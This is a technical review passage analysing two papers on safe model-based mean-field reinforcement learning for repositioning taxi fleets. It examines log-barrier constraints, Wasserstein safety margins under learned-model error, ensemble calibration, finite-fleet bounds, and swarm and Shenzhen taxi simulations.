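Both papers enforce the constraint with a log barrier, which also adds a term to the reward, λ log(H(μ) − C). The term's slope is λ/(H(μ) − C), so it works like an entropy bonus whose coefficient rises as the slack, H(μ) − C, shrinks. With λ = 1, the coefficient is 1 when the slack is 1 and 10 when the slack is 0.1. The objective is finite only if the policy keeps H(μ) strictly above C. The barrier also rewards extra entropy when the constraint is already satisfied, so the 2025 paper warns that the resulting policy may differ from the solution of the original constrained problem.

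## Carrying the constraint from a learned model to the real population

A log barrier keeps the population inside the safe set only if the planner can predict where the population will go. Jusup and colleagues (2024) treat the transition function f as unknown, because traffic depends on local roads and driver behavior. The planner learns a model of f from past trips and plans with it, so a policy that is safe under the model may break the constraint in real traffic.

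In the three-cell map, a fleet starts at the reference ν0 = (0.6, 0.4, 0) under a closeness constraint with C = 0.35. The model predicts that one step of the policy leads to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), at distance 0.3 from the reference, which is within the constraint. If the roads are clearer than the model predicts, 60 per cent of the vehicles at 0 might reach 0.5, rather than the predicted half, and every vehicle at 0.5 might reach 1. The real population would then be (0.24, 0.36, 0.4), at distance 0.38, which violates the constraint.

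### How much slack covers the error

Let μ̃ be the predicted population and μ the real one. W1 is a metric, so the distance from μ to ν0 is at most the distance from μ to μ̃ plus the distance from μ̃ to ν0. The same holds with μ and μ̃ exchanged, and together the two inequalities give

|W1(μ̃, ν0) − W1(μ, ν0)| ≤ W1(μ̃, μ)

This is the reverse triangle inequality. It gives the closeness constraint a Lipschitz constant of 1. The separation constraint has the same constant because changing the sign of W1 does not change the absolute difference between two distances. In the example, μ̃ and μ are 0.08 apart, and their distances from the reference also differ by 0.08.

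For a general safety function with Lipschitz constant L_h, the slack under the model and the real slack differ by at most L_h × W1(μ̃, μ). Suppose the planner has a number M(t) that is at least W1(μ̃, μ) at step t. (The paper writes C with two subscripts for this number, which is easy to confuse with the threshold.) The planner then replaces the original constraint with a stricter one:

h_C(μ̃(t)) ≥ L_h × M(t)

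The right side is the safety margin. The real slack is at least the predicted slack minus the margin, so it cannot be negative. With C = 0.4 in the example, the predicted slack is 0.1, the margin is 0.08, and the real slack is 0.02.

This step is sound for any Lipschitz safety function. Finding M(t) is the hard part, because the planner does not know μ.

### What the model has to provide

For each situation z (a vehicle's state, the population distribution and the action), the model gives a best guess m(z) of where the vehicle will go and an uncertainty σ(z) for each coordinate. More data can reduce this uncertainty, which is about f and does not include the random noise in each vehicle's move.

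Jusup and colleagues assume that the model is calibrated. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(z) − m(z)| ≤ β × σ(z)

in every coordinate, for every situation and in every episode at once. An episode is one run of the policy, such as an evening, and β is a factor that widens the bounds. The functions that stay within the bounds form the confidence set. Any two of them differ by at most 2βσ(z), since one may lie at the top of the interval and the other at the bottom.

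The proof also assumes that the transition function, the policy and the uncertainty are Lipschitz continuous, with constants L_f, L_π and L_σ. The distance between two inputs is the sum of the differences in state and action and the W1 distance between the populations. The paper also assumes this of the reward, but the safety margin does not depend on it.

### How the error grows from step to step

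Let e(t) = W1(μ̃(t), μ(t)). Both populations start from the same distribution, so e(0) = 0. To bound e(t + 1), we pair the predicted vehicles with the real ones using an optimal transport plan at step t, and give both vehicles in each pair the same random noise.

After one step, part of the gap between a pair comes from the model itself, which can be wrong by at most 2βσ. The rest comes from the fact that the two vehicles were already in different situations. Their states differ by some distance g, their populations by e(t), and their actions by at most L_π × (g + e(t)). The transition function turns this into a gap of at most L_f × (1 + L_π) × (g + e(t)). The average of g over all pairs is e(t), so

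e(t + 1) ≤ 2β × (average σ) + 2 L_f (1 + L_π) × e(t)

This recursion is not in the paper, which uses a looser lemma from Pásztor and colleagues. The lemma has a growth factor of

L̄ = 1 + 2(1 + L_π)(L_f + 2βL_σ)

and averages σ over the real population. Since the planner does not know that population, Jusup and colleagues replace the average with the largest uncertainty anywhere, and arrive at

M(t) = 2β × t × L̄^(t−1) × max σ

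If L_f, L_π and β all equal 1 and σ is constant, so that L_σ = 0, then L̄ = 5. At step 12, the last in the Shenzhen simulations, M is 2 × 12 × 5¹¹ = 1,171,875,000 times the largest uncertainty.

The table compares the paper's formula with the recursion. "No crowding" means that neither traffic nor the policy responds to the population distribution, which reduces the recursion's growth factor from 4 to 2. The last column gives the largest uncertainty for which the paper's formula leaves any room under a closeness constraint with C = 0.05 on a 10 km map.

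| Step | M / max σ, paper's formula | Recursion | Recursion, no crowding | Largest usable σ, paper's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 250 m |
| 3 | 150 | 42 | 14 | 3.3 m |
| 6 | 37,500 | 2,730 | 126 | 1.3 cm |
| 12 | 1.17 billion | 11.2 million | 8,190 | 0.0004 mm |

No traffic model predicts a car's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The recursion is about 100 times better at step 12, but it would still require an accuracy of 0.04 mm. It needs σ only at the situations that the model predicts, which the planner can compute.

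Some of this growth is real. Suppose a vehicle's next position is s + a and the policy is a = s − 0.5, which pushes vehicles away from the middle of the map. Each step doubles the existing error and adds up to 2σ more, so until vehicles reach the edge of the map, the error can equal the bound in the no-crowding column.

Reversing the policy to a = 0.5 − s sends every vehicle to 0.5 wherever it started. This erases earlier errors, so W1(μ̃, μ) never exceeds 2σ. L_f and L_π are still 1, so the bounds in the table don't change, and at step 12 the paper's formula is too large by a factor of more than 500 million. The formula uses the smoothness of the policy and of the dynamics separately, so it never accounts for the policy correcting errors. A planner could get a much tighter bound by analyzing the policy and dynamics together.

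The lemma also uses straight-line distance, whereas the 2024 paper uses city-block distance, so in two dimensions the printed bound can be too small at the first step by a factor of up to 1.41. This error is minor next to the growth factor, but a strict guarantee would require correcting it.

### When no policy qualifies

The slack under a closeness constraint is at most C, and equals C only when the population matches the reference exactly. So once the margin reaches C, even a fleet that the model predicts will match the reference exactly fails the stricter constraint. For a separation constraint, the maximum slack is C less than the largest possible distance from the risky reference.

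The problem is worst in early episodes, when the planner has little data and σ is large. Jusup and colleagues state that their policy is guaranteed to be safe if the set of safe distributions is not empty. This condition is too weak, because under a closeness constraint the set always contains ν0. The planner needs a policy whose predicted slack exceeds the margin at every step.

The planner can cap M(t) at the diameter of the map, since no two populations are farther apart than that. The cap does not help with closeness constraints, because a threshold larger than the diameter excludes nothing.

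The margin could stay large however long the fleet operates, although the paper expects it to approach zero as data accumulates. The formula uses the largest σ over all situations, including populations concentrated in a single cell. A safe policy never produces those populations, so the planner never collects data on them, and a model with calibrated bounds may remain very uncertain about them. Averaging σ over the predicted population, as in the recursion, avoids this problem.

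Another option is to replan after every step. If the platform observes where its vehicles are every fifteen minutes and restarts the prediction from there, only the first row of the table matters for the next step, and an uncertainty of up to 250 metres is tolerable. However, a population can be safe now and still have no safe way to continue, so the planner has to look further ahead than the step it can certify.

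### Choosing a policy under an optimistic model

The planner can use any model in the confidence set. Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning (Safe-M³-UCRL) picks the one with the highest predicted reward, which is the "upper-confidence" rule in its name. The policy performs well if that prediction is accurate. Otherwise, the fleet collects data where the model overestimated the reward, which improves the next model.

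Searching over all functions in the confidence set is intractable, so the algorithm uses an auxiliary control η, which takes values between −1 and 1 in each coordinate:

f̃(z) = m(z) + β × σ(z) × η(z)

If the best guess for a vehicle's next position is 0.6 and βσ is 0.1, setting η = −1 gives 0.5 and η = 1 gives 0.7. The planner optimises η together with the policy, as though η were a control input that could steer the vehicles within the error bounds. Jusup and colleagues call this hallucinated control. The fleet then runs the policy without η.

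Optimism about the reward does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the margin covers the distance between the real dynamics and every model in the confidence set.

The paper uses the covariance matrix where the formula above has σ. By the paper's definitions, the diagonal of that matrix is σ², so an uncertainty of 0.1 would let η shift the prediction by only 0.01, and the search would cover only a small part of the confidence set. This is probably a notation error, and for σ below 1 it affects exploration but not safety.

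### The barrier and the learning loop

The stricter constraint enters the objective through the log barrier. At each step the planner adds

λ log(h_C(μ̃) − L_h × M)

to the reward, where the weight λ is positive. The logarithm has a value only while the predicted slack exceeds the margin. The complete loop is:

```
fit a first model to initial data
for each episode n = 1, ..., N:
    compute M(t) for t = 1, ..., T from the model's uncertainty
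    find the policy π and the control η that maximise the expected sum of
        reward(t) + λ log(slack(t+1) − L_h M(t+1))    for t = 0, ..., T−1
    run π for one episode, without η
    record the moves of the representative agent
    refit the model to all recorded moves
return the last policy
```

When f is known, σ and the margin are zero, and the same loop enforces the original constraint.

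For the inner maximisation, the simulations use a differentiable simulator that rolls the population forward through all T steps. The planner then updates the policy network's weights using the gradient of the total objective. The paper also gives a version for simulators without gradients, in which a second network learns the value of a whole population and policy together. A value for one vehicle's state and action would be ambiguous because the reward depends on what all the other vehicles do.

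Under a closeness constraint, the barrier also determines how strongly the potential φ penalises each state. By the chain rule, a vehicle in state s receives a penalty of

λ φ(s) / (C − W1(μ̃, ν0) − M)

In the three-cell example, φ(s) = s and W1 = 0.3. With C = 0.5, λ = 1 and no margin, the penalties at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0, 2.5 and 5. A margin of 0.1 halves the slack and doubles the penalties to 0, 5 and 10. A planner who is less sure of the model uses a larger margin, and so pushes vehicles harder towards the reference even when the predicted population is the same. Only the differences between penalties matter, because adding a constant to φ penalises every vehicle equally. Under a separation constraint, the vehicle instead receives a bonus of λφ(s)/(W1 − C − M).

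The weight λ determines how far from the boundary the policy stops. If the reward rises by r for each unit of distance from the reference, the best policy leaves a gap of λ/r between the slack and the margin. With λ = 1, the gap is 0.01 when r = 100 and 0.1 when r = 10. In the second case, under a threshold of C = 0.05, the fleet would stay at the reference. So λ has to be small relative to r × C, or the barrier reduces the reward more than the constraint itself does.

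Two practical gaps remain. The inner optimisation starts from a randomly initialised network, and if that first policy violates the stricter constraint at any step, the logarithm is undefined and there is no gradient to follow. The printed algorithm has no rule for this case. In the swarm benchmark, an unconstrained random policy collected the data for the first model, so the guarantee begins only after the initial data collection.

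### What the simulations assumed

The swarm benchmark shows that the simulations cannot have used the printed formula for M(t). Its agents move on a ring of length 1 for 100 steps, and an agent's next position is s + a/100 plus noise, so L_f = 1. Even if the policy gives every agent the same action, L̄ is at least 3, and M(100) is at least 200 × 3⁹⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁴⁹ times the largest uncertainty. At the strictest setting, p = 0.95, the constraint never has more than 0.23 of slack. No neural network produces an uncertainty small enough for M(100) to fit within that slack.

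The paper does not report which margin the simulations used instead. Its lists of settings give L_h, β and λ, but not L_f, L_π, L_σ or M(t). Jusup and colleagues released their code in December 2023, with configuration files and trained checkpoints, and readers can look for the margin there.

The vehicle simulation also departs from the theory. Passengers take vehicles to random destinations, with probabilities that depend on the cell where the trip starts. Two vehicles on opposite sides of a cell boundary can therefore have quite different destination probabilities, however close together they are. This transition is not a Lipschitz function plus Gaussian noise, so the lemma does not cover it.

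The values of L_h are the easiest to check, because L_h is a property of the safety function that a planner has to prove rather than tune. Both simulations constrain entropy, with L_h = 0.1 for vehicles and 0.0001 for the swarm. On the Shenzhen grid, a fleet parked in the central cell is at a W1 distance of about 0.5 from the uniform distribution. With L_h = 0.1, the entropies of these two distributions could differ by at most 0.05, but they differ by 6.44, the full range. In the same comparison for the swarm benchmark, the entropies could differ by at most 0.000025, but they differ by 4.6. For a W1 constraint the correct constant is 1, so for the same M(t) the margin would be 10 times larger than in the vehicle simulation and 10,000 times larger than in the swarm benchmark.

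### Whether a neural ensemble is calibrated

Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models with built-in error bounds, are provably calibrated under certain regularity conditions. They scale poorly to large datasets and many dimensions, so the simulations use an ensemble of ten small neural networks instead. Each network predicts the next state, and m(z) and σ(z) are the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions.

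Jusup and colleagues acknowledge that such an ensemble does not guarantee calibration. If all ten networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree, so σ is close to zero and the margin nearly disappears where the model is wrong. This can easily happen in parts of the map that no training trip has visited.

The choice β = 1 is also optimistic about the model's accuracy. The proof needs the bound to hold everywhere at once. But even in the favourable case where the true value behaves like an eleventh draw from the normal distribution that produced the ten predictions, it lies within one standard deviation of their average only about 63 per cent of the time. Both coordinates of a position do so about 40 per cent of the time if they are independent.

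A planner can recalibrate the ensemble by comparing its one-step predictions with observed outcomes and increasing σ until the bounds contain those outcomes often enough. The paper mentions this option and reports that its simulations did not need it, since the estimates were accurate enough for training. Good training results show that the average prediction is useful, but a safety margin depends on the worst errors. Even after recalibration on past trips, the bounds could be too narrow, because a new policy may take the fleet into situations that those trips do not cover.

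Data are also scarce. One representative agent supplies 12 observations per evening, or 960 over 80 evenings, while in the theory the model's inputs include the share of vehicles in each of 625 cells.

### From infinitely many vehicles to 10,000

Even a perfect model predicts only the distribution μ of an infinite fleet. Suppose first that N vehicles take positions independently according to μ, and call their actual distribution μ_N. By the triangle inequality, random variation can increase the W1 distance from the reference by at most W1(μ_N, μ).

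A matching argument bounds the difference for any μ on a square map. Divide the map into four squares, each of those into four, and so on for L rounds. Pair the mass of μ_N with the mass of μ inside the smallest squares as far as possible, then pair what is left inside the next larger squares, and continue up to the whole map. If D is the diameter of the map, mass paired inside a square of round k travels at most D/2^k. The share still unpaired after round k is the total variation between μ_N and μ on the 4^k squares of that round, which averages at most 2^k/(2√N). Adding up the rounds gives

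average W1(μ_N, μ) ≤ D × (1/2^L + L/(2√N))

For 10,000 vehicles the best choice is L = 7, which makes the bracket 0.0078 + 0.035 = 0.043. Multiplying by the unit square's city-block diameter of 2 gives a bound of 0.086, or about 1.2 km on the Shenzhen map.

The same argument works in other dimensions, with 2^(dk) boxes in round k. The table gives the bound as a percentage of the diameter.

| Dimensions of the state | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
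|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 35% | 17% |

With 100 times as many agents, the bound falls by a factor of 10 on a line, but only by a factor of about 2 in six dimensions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) gives N^(−1/d) as the exact rate for a d-dimensional distribution, which matches the lower rows. On a line, ordinary sampling noise keeps the rate at 1/√N, and on a plane the bound has an extra logarithmic factor. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) proves bounds for every dimension, both on the average distance and on the probability of a large deviation. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (2022) focuses on explicit constants.

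The bound of 0.086 is conservative. For vehicles spread uniformly over the square, W1 is at least the average distance from a random point to the nearest vehicle, which is about 0.006, or 86 metres in Shenzhen. The true value lies between these two bounds. A planner who knows μ can estimate it more closely by repeatedly drawing 10,000 random positions from μ and computing W1 for each draw.

A safety constraint needs more than the average, because the fleet may do worse than average on a given evening. Moving one vehicle changes the distance to the reference by at most D/N. A standard inequality then limits the probability of exceeding the average by x to exp(−2Nx²/D²), which is 1 per cent for x = 0.03. So if the infinite population stays within C − 0.116 of the reference, a fleet of 10,000 satisfies the closeness constraint at a given step with probability at least 99 per cent. A separation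 constraint needs the same allowance in the other direction.

This bound does not depend on the grid, whereas the bound of Mondal and colleagues grows with the number of cells. As the grid gets finer, the share of vehicles in each cell matches the prediction less well, but the vehicles are still close to where they should be. W1 is insensitive to such small-scale variation, which makes it a poor safeguard against a hazard but is an advantage here.

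All of this assumes that the vehicles' positions are independent, which holds at the start of an episode but not necessarily later. The policy responds to the population distribution, so if every vehicle reacts to the same chance surplus in one district, their next moves are correlated. The error can then grow from step to step, just as model error does. With all constants equal to 1, it can grow by a factor of up to 4 per step. The finite-fleet test by Jusup and colleagues includes this feedback because they give the policy the fleet's actual distribution.

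The platform can break the loop by computing the predicted distribution μ(t) before the episode starts and giving it to the policy. If traffic itself does not depend on crowding, the vehicles then move independently, and the allowance stays at 0.116 at every step. However, the fleet no longer reacts when its real distribution drifts from the prediction, which matters most when the model is poor.

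## What the simulations tested and found

All the simulations in the two papers by Jusup and colleagues constrain entropy, not the Wasserstein distance W1, so they test the log barrier and the population model but not the 2024 paper's Wasserstein constraint.

A brief literature search found no published experiment in which a learning algorithm had to satisfy a W1 constraint on a population. The closest examples put a distance in the reward instead. In *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control* (2026), a population on a ring of ten states learns to match a target distribution and is penalized at every step for deviating from it. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) has two competing populations on a 5 × 5 grid. Each population's planner loses reward for the population's distance from its own target, for movement and for overlap with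 the other population. Neither example limits the distance, so a planner can accept a large one if the rest of the reward makes up for it.

The survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* suggests using the Wasserstein distance to check whether training has converged. If it has, the average distance between the populations from successive rounds of training shrinks to zero.

### A swarm on a ring

The first benchmark in the 2024 paper is a swarm of infinitely many agents on a ring of length 1, divided into 100 cells. At each of an episode's 100 steps, an agent chooses a velocity between −7 and 7 and moves by a hundredth of it, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Faster movement reduces the reward. The reward for position has a peak of 21.7 at position 0.25 and a much lower peak of −21.7 at 0.75, so a greedy swarm gathers around 0.25.

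Jusup and colleagues (2024) replaced the crowding penalty of older methods with an entropy constraint. They trained policies at entropy fractions including p = 0.5 and p = 0.95, with ten random initialisations for each. Every episode started from the uniform distribution, which satisfies any entropy threshold.

At p = 0.95, learning was volatile at first because the initial data came from a random policy that had left parts of the problem unexplored. By the fifth episode the model approximated the dynamics well, and after about 50 episodes all ten runs performed as well as policies trained on the true dynamics. These policies kept the swarm above the threshold throughout the episode, whereas policies trained with the crowding penalty did not.

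At p = 0.5, the swarm settled into the same distribution as under the crowding penalty, and both satisfied the threshold by a similar margin. But this run does not test the constraint, because no policy could have violated it. Even if every agent aimed at the same point, the noise would scatter the swarm into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. On 100 cells, that curve has 81 per cent of the maximum entropy, and aiming at different points can only raise the entropy.

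The continuous-time version with the crowding penalty has an exact solution, a density proportional to e^(2 sin(2πs)). The density is 3.2 times its average at position 0.25 and 0.06 times its average at 0.75. Its entropy on 100 cells is log 100 − 0.57 = 4.03, or 87.6 per cent of the maximum.

The next table compares this optimum with estimates for other settings. None of these figures are measurements from the paper. The three estimates marked "about" or "above" come from a search over densities of the form e^(κ sin(2πs)), a family that includes the exact optimum at κ = 2.

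| Swarm | Share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|
| Every agent aims at one point | 81% |
| No penalty and no constraint | about 87% |
| Crowding penalty, exact optimum | 87.6% |
| Log barrier with p = 0.5 | about 92% |
| Log barrier with p = 0.95 | above 99% |

The crowding penalty has little effect on this benchmark because noise and the cost of movement already keep the swarm spread out. Any extra spreading at p = 0.5 comes from the barrier's slope, not from the threshold. Jusup and colleagues used a barrier weight of λ = 15, and the slack at the exact optimum is 1.73, so the barrier acts like an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 15/1.73 ≈ 8.7, compared with 1 for the crowding penalty. The barrier changes the distribution only moderately because the reward for position varies by about 47 around the ring.

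At p = 0.95 the constraint binds, because the exact optimum falls short of the threshold. The slack is at most 0.23, so the barrier's coefficient is at least 65, which is large enough to push the swarm well past the required 95 per cent and almost to uniformity.

At high thresholds, the learned policies push agents around the ring in one direction. The paper describes this as a way to keep the swarm uniform, but a uniform swarm would stay uniform without it because the noise is the same everywhere. In the continuous-time version, a policy without this circulation can maintain the same distribution at a lower movement cost, so the learned policies are probably not optimal.

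### What a W1 threshold would mean on the ring

The exact optimum is at a W1 distance of about 0.14 from the uniform distribution, by the earlier formula for rings. The largest possible distance is 0.25, with every agent at one point, but the noise keeps any swarm within about 0.17. So if the reference is uniform, every swarm would satisfy a closeness constraint with C above about 0.17, which would test as little as p = 0.5 did. A constraint with C below about 0.14 would exclude the optimum.

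The entropy thresholds also limit the W1 distance from the uniform distribution. This distance is at most 0.096 for a swarm at p = 0.95 and at most 0.23 for a swarm at p = 0.5.

A threshold of C = 0.1 would properly test the constraint, but not with λ = 15. Near the uniform distribution, the reward rises by about 107 per unit of W1, so the barrier would require a slack of 15/107 ≈ 0.14. This is larger than the threshold itself, so the swarm would stay uniform. With λ = 1, the swarm would move away from uniform and stop with W1 about 0.01 below the threshold.

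### Taxis in Shenzhen

The second test in the 2024 paper simulates an infinite taxi fleet in central Shenzhen, using five weeks of trips recorded between January and September 2016. The simulation covers one evening from 19:00 to 22:00, in twelve 15-minute steps on the 25 × 25 grid. At each step, passengers first take some vehicles to destinations drawn from the recorded trips. The policy then repositions the vehicles, with noise that leaves about 95 per cent of them within 480 metres of their assigned positions. The reward is −KL(ρ0, μ), where ρ0 is the distribution of demand, so the penalty is greatest where there are many customers and few vehicles.

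The demand has an entropy fraction of 0.67. Jusup and colleagues required the fleet's to be at least 0.85, so the vehicles had to be spread more evenly than the demand. An unconstrained policy matched the demand closely and fell below the threshold. The constrained policy also sent vehicles to residential districts in the northwest and northeast, and it met the threshold at every step.

When a single vehicle collected the data, the policy needed about 80 episodes to match one trained on the true dynamics, and its performance was volatile for the first 60. With five vehicles it needed 25 episodes, and with ten it needed 15. Ten vehicles collect more data in total (15 × 12 × 10 = 1,800 observations, compared with 80 × 12 = 960 for one vehicle), but the policy reaches that performance 65 evenings sooner.

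Those early evenings matter for safety because a real platform would have to run the poor early policies on real streets. The paper doesn't report how many violations occurred during training.

### Why the fleet spread more than required

The final fleet reached an entropy fraction of 0.96, well above the required 0.85. Policies trained with a threshold of 0.5 never fell below 0.85. Jusup and colleagues take both results as evidence that the method is conservative, but the log barrier alone can explain them.

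Suppose that demand is spread evenly over 75 busy cells, which gives an entropy fraction of 0.67, and that the planner can place vehicles wherever it likes. It puts a share q of the fleet evenly in the busy cells and the rest evenly in the other 550. The reward is then log q. With no safety margin, the planner maximises

log q + λ log(H(q) − C)

where H(q) is the entropy of the fleet. The table gives the solutions, using the paper's λ = 1 and a smaller value for comparison.

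| Threshold | Barrier weight λ | Share in busy cells | Entropy fraction | Result in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 42% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 73% | 0.84 | never below 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 66% | 0.88 | not tested |
| 0.85 | none, fleet exactly at the threshold | 72% | 0.85 | not tested |

This simple model has no passengers, noise or learned dynamics, yet it comes within about a point of both results. It also suggests that the barrier is more conservative than the rule requires, leaving only 42 per cent of the fleet to serve the busy cells when the rule would allow 72 per cent. Most of this loss comes from the choice of λ, and a planner could avoid that part by using a smaller value.

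Even an entropy fraction of 0.96 constrains W1 only loosely. A fleet with that fraction could still be up to 0.29 map widths, or about 4 km, from the uniform distribution in city-block distance. At the required fraction of 0.85, it could be up to 0.54 map widths away, or about 7.4 km. The largest possible distance is 1 map width, when every vehicle is in one corner.

### From the infinite fleet to 10,000 taxis

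Jusup and colleagues then tested the policy on finite fleets, with 100 random runs for each fleet size. Performance improved with fleet size and approached that of the infinite fleet. It was already good with 10,000 vehicles, fewer than the about 17,000 in the real fleet in 2016. The difference between policies trained on learned dynamics and those trained on true dynamics also became insignificant.

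With 10,000 vehicles, the entropy fraction fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The paper attributes the drop to errors in approximating the population distribution. Random scatter accounts for only a small part of it. If 10,000 vehicles choose their cells independently, the measured entropy falls by about 624/(2 × 10,000) = 0.031 on average, which lowers the fraction by half a percentage point. The policy may also contribute to the drop, because it reacts to the fleet's actual distribution, including chance surpluses. Another possible cause is that the infinite model represents each cell by a single point, while real vehicles can be anywhere in the cell.

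The fleet stayed safe because it had seven points to spare. With λ = 0.1, the simple model above stops at 0.88, and the same four-point drop would take the fleet to 0.84, just below the threshold. Fu and Dubey point out that the method makes no allowance for random fluctuations in a finite population, and the excess spreading that reduces the reward may also have hidden this weakness. A planner who lowers λ to recover the reward should add an explicit allowance for the size of the fleet.

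### Vehicles in the water

Another problem was that some of the 10,000 vehicles were in areas of water or on land without roads after the last step. Jusup and colleagues say this happened because the constraint applies to the population as a whole, not to each vehicle, and because the finite fleet only approximates the infinite one.

The excess spreading probably made this worse. The follow-up paper excludes 154 non-operational cells. If these are all quiet cells in the simple model, they hold 16 per cent of the fleet at λ = 1, but only 8 per cent when the fleet is exactly at the threshold.

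A W1 closeness constraint would not have kept the vehicles out of the water either, because a threshold of one cell width would let every vehicle beside a river move one cell into it.

### The follow-up with 18,000 vehicles

Jusup and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed simulator from the same taxi data. It covers 16:00 to 22:00 in 18 steps of 20 minutes, with a fleet of 18,000 vehicles. Every minute, it assigns waiting riders to available vehicles to minimize the total pickup distance. No pickup can be longer than about 850 metres, and riders give up after five minutes.

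The entropy constraint ignores repositioning vehicles, which stop counting as available as soon as they receive the order to move. A policy can therefore raise the entropy by ordering vehicles out of a crowded district.

The planner is given all of the dynamics except the chance that an available vehicle finds a rider. One version of the method learns this chance with a neural network, and the other predicts it by solving an optimal transport problem between vehicles and riders. The simulations use optimal transport only for this prediction, not for the safety constraint.

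The 2024 algorithm has a safety margin for model error, but neither version in the follow-up does, so the follow-up tests the barrier with a fairly accurate model. The learned version collects one observation per operational cell at every step, 471 times as many as a single representative vehicle would, and converges within two episodes.

In ten simulation runs, the policy trained with p = 0.85 always satisfied its constraint. A policy trained only for profit violated the same threshold almost immediately. A policy trained with p = 0.5 also stayed above 0.85, though by a smaller margin, as in the 2024 paper.

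### How the barrier weight affects the result

An appendix to the 2025 paper reports the reward and the logarithm of the slack for different values of λ. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of vehicles that find riders with how closely the available vehicles match demand. The next table converts the paper's logarithms to entropy fractions, using a maximum entropy of log 471.

| λ | Reward, p = 0.5 | Entropy fraction, p = 0.5 | Reward, p = 0.85 | Entropy fraction, p = 0.85 |
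|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

At p = 0.85, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 adds about one point of entropy and lowers the reward by 0.08. Raising it from 1 to 100 lowers the reward by another 0.30 and adds almost no entropy. Jusup and colleagues used λ = 1 in all their main experiments because it puts the barrier and the reward on a similar scale. Their results suggest that 0.1 would have been better for the infinite fleet, although it would leave less slack for a finite fleet's fluctuations.

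The threshold of 0.5 never binds in these runs. Even with λ = 0.01, the entropy fraction is about 0.87. The barrier cannot explain this, since its coefficient at that point is only about 0.004. Demand and passenger trips probably spread the available vehicles that far by themselves.

### The cost of accessibility

In the follow-up, raising p from 0 to 0.5 reduced vehicle utilisation by less than 5 per cent in the best case, and Jusup and colleagues conclude that a platform can guarantee access without giving up much efficiency. But the threshold of 0.5 does not bind, so this figure measures the effect of adding a barrier and changing the training setup (the profit-driven policy was trained from a uniform fleet, the others from a fleet that matched demand), not the effect of a binding requirement. Performance did drop significantly when the planner required very high accessibility.

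In the paper, accessibility is the share of zones with at least one available vehicle. This is a lenient measure for 18,000 vehicles in 471 zones, an average of 38 per zone. Even so, the entropy constraint does not guarantee a vehicle in every zone, since at p = 0.85 a fleet can leave 283 zones empty.

The comparison policies were weak. Without any repositioning, about 70 per cent of vehicles found riders, and about 65 per cent of zones had at least nine in ten requests served. Two linear programmes, one that keeps the supply in each zone constant and one that adapts to demand over time, did no better. According to the appendix, both assign the same cost to every relocation regardless of distance, and the first does not account for how many vehicles are available. The learned policies beat all three, but a comparison with a competent dispatch system would be more informative.

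Of the two new methods, the learned one was up to 5 per cent better on most measures, though it tended to order more repositioning trips and led to longer pickups.

### Running times

| Method | Training | One decision for the fleet, CPU | One decision for the fleet, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned matching | 25.4 minutes | 15 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| Optimal transport matching | 39.6 minutes | 15 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
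| Linear programme, constant supply | none | 18.9 minutes | not tested |
| Linear programme, adaptive | none | 12.3 minutes | not tested |

On the same type of hardware, the new policies are about 50 to 75 times faster than the linear programmes. The speed matters because, with 20-minute steps, a decision that takes 19 minutes to compute is nearly out of date when it is ready.

Jusup and colleagues recommend the optimal transport version when training time is short, but in their measurements it took longer to train than the other version. They attribute this to solving the transport problem on a CPU, which takes up most of the training time, and they expect the optimal transport version to be faster than the other if it runs entirely on a GPU.

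### Changes in demand and starting positions

The follow-up also tested the policies on demand not used in training. Adding a little random noise to the hourly demand hardly changed accessibility. Shuffling the order of the time steps raised accessibility slightly for two of the three policies and lowered it negligibly for the third, which was trained with p = 0.85.

A harder test added a surge of requests, such as a concert might cause, in four quiet zones in the northeast between 20:00 and 21:00. With 1,300 requests, the new policies with an accessibility constraint served 70 to 85 per cent of riders, while the linear programmes and doing nothing served only 30 to 40 per cent. With 5,200 requests, every policy served less than half. The policy with p = 0.85 did best in both cases because it had kept more vehicles in quiet districts, and the profit-driven policy did worst because it had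 left almost none there.

This result is the best practical argument for a population constraint in either paper. A planner who follows past demand exactly has no reserve when demand changes. The entropy constraint provides one without requiring a prediction of where the next surge will be. The paper does not test a surge in the city centre, which might give the opposite result because the constraint takes vehicles away from there.

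The fleet's starting positions affected some policies more than others. Jusup and colleagues trained the constrained policies on fleets that started in positions matching demand. When the fleet started evenly spread instead, service fulfilment fell by almost 20 per cent under the optimal transport policy with p = 0.5, but hardly changed under the learned policy with p = 0.85. All the policies stabilised over the evening.

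### One city in 2016

Both papers train and evaluate their policies on the same five weeks of Shenzhen taxi data. The results show that the approach can handle a map and fleet of realistic size, and that the barrier keeps an entropy constraint satisfied in the simulator. Neither paper holds out any recorded days for testing, and the altered demand patterns in the follow-up are variations on the training data, so the results do not show how a policy trained on one month's trips would perform in the next month.

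Shenzhen's evening demand is also unusually easy to serve. It is balanced enough that vehicles do fairly well without any repositioning, and it changes little over time. The demand distributions of successive 20-minute periods differ by about 1.5 per cent on average and 4 per cent at most, where 0 means identical and 100 per cent means completely different. In a city where most evening trips run from the centre to the suburbs, those trips would keep moving the fleet out of the safe set, and the policy would have to do much more repositioning to bring it back. Such a city would be a harder test of the constraint, whether the planner used entropy or W1.

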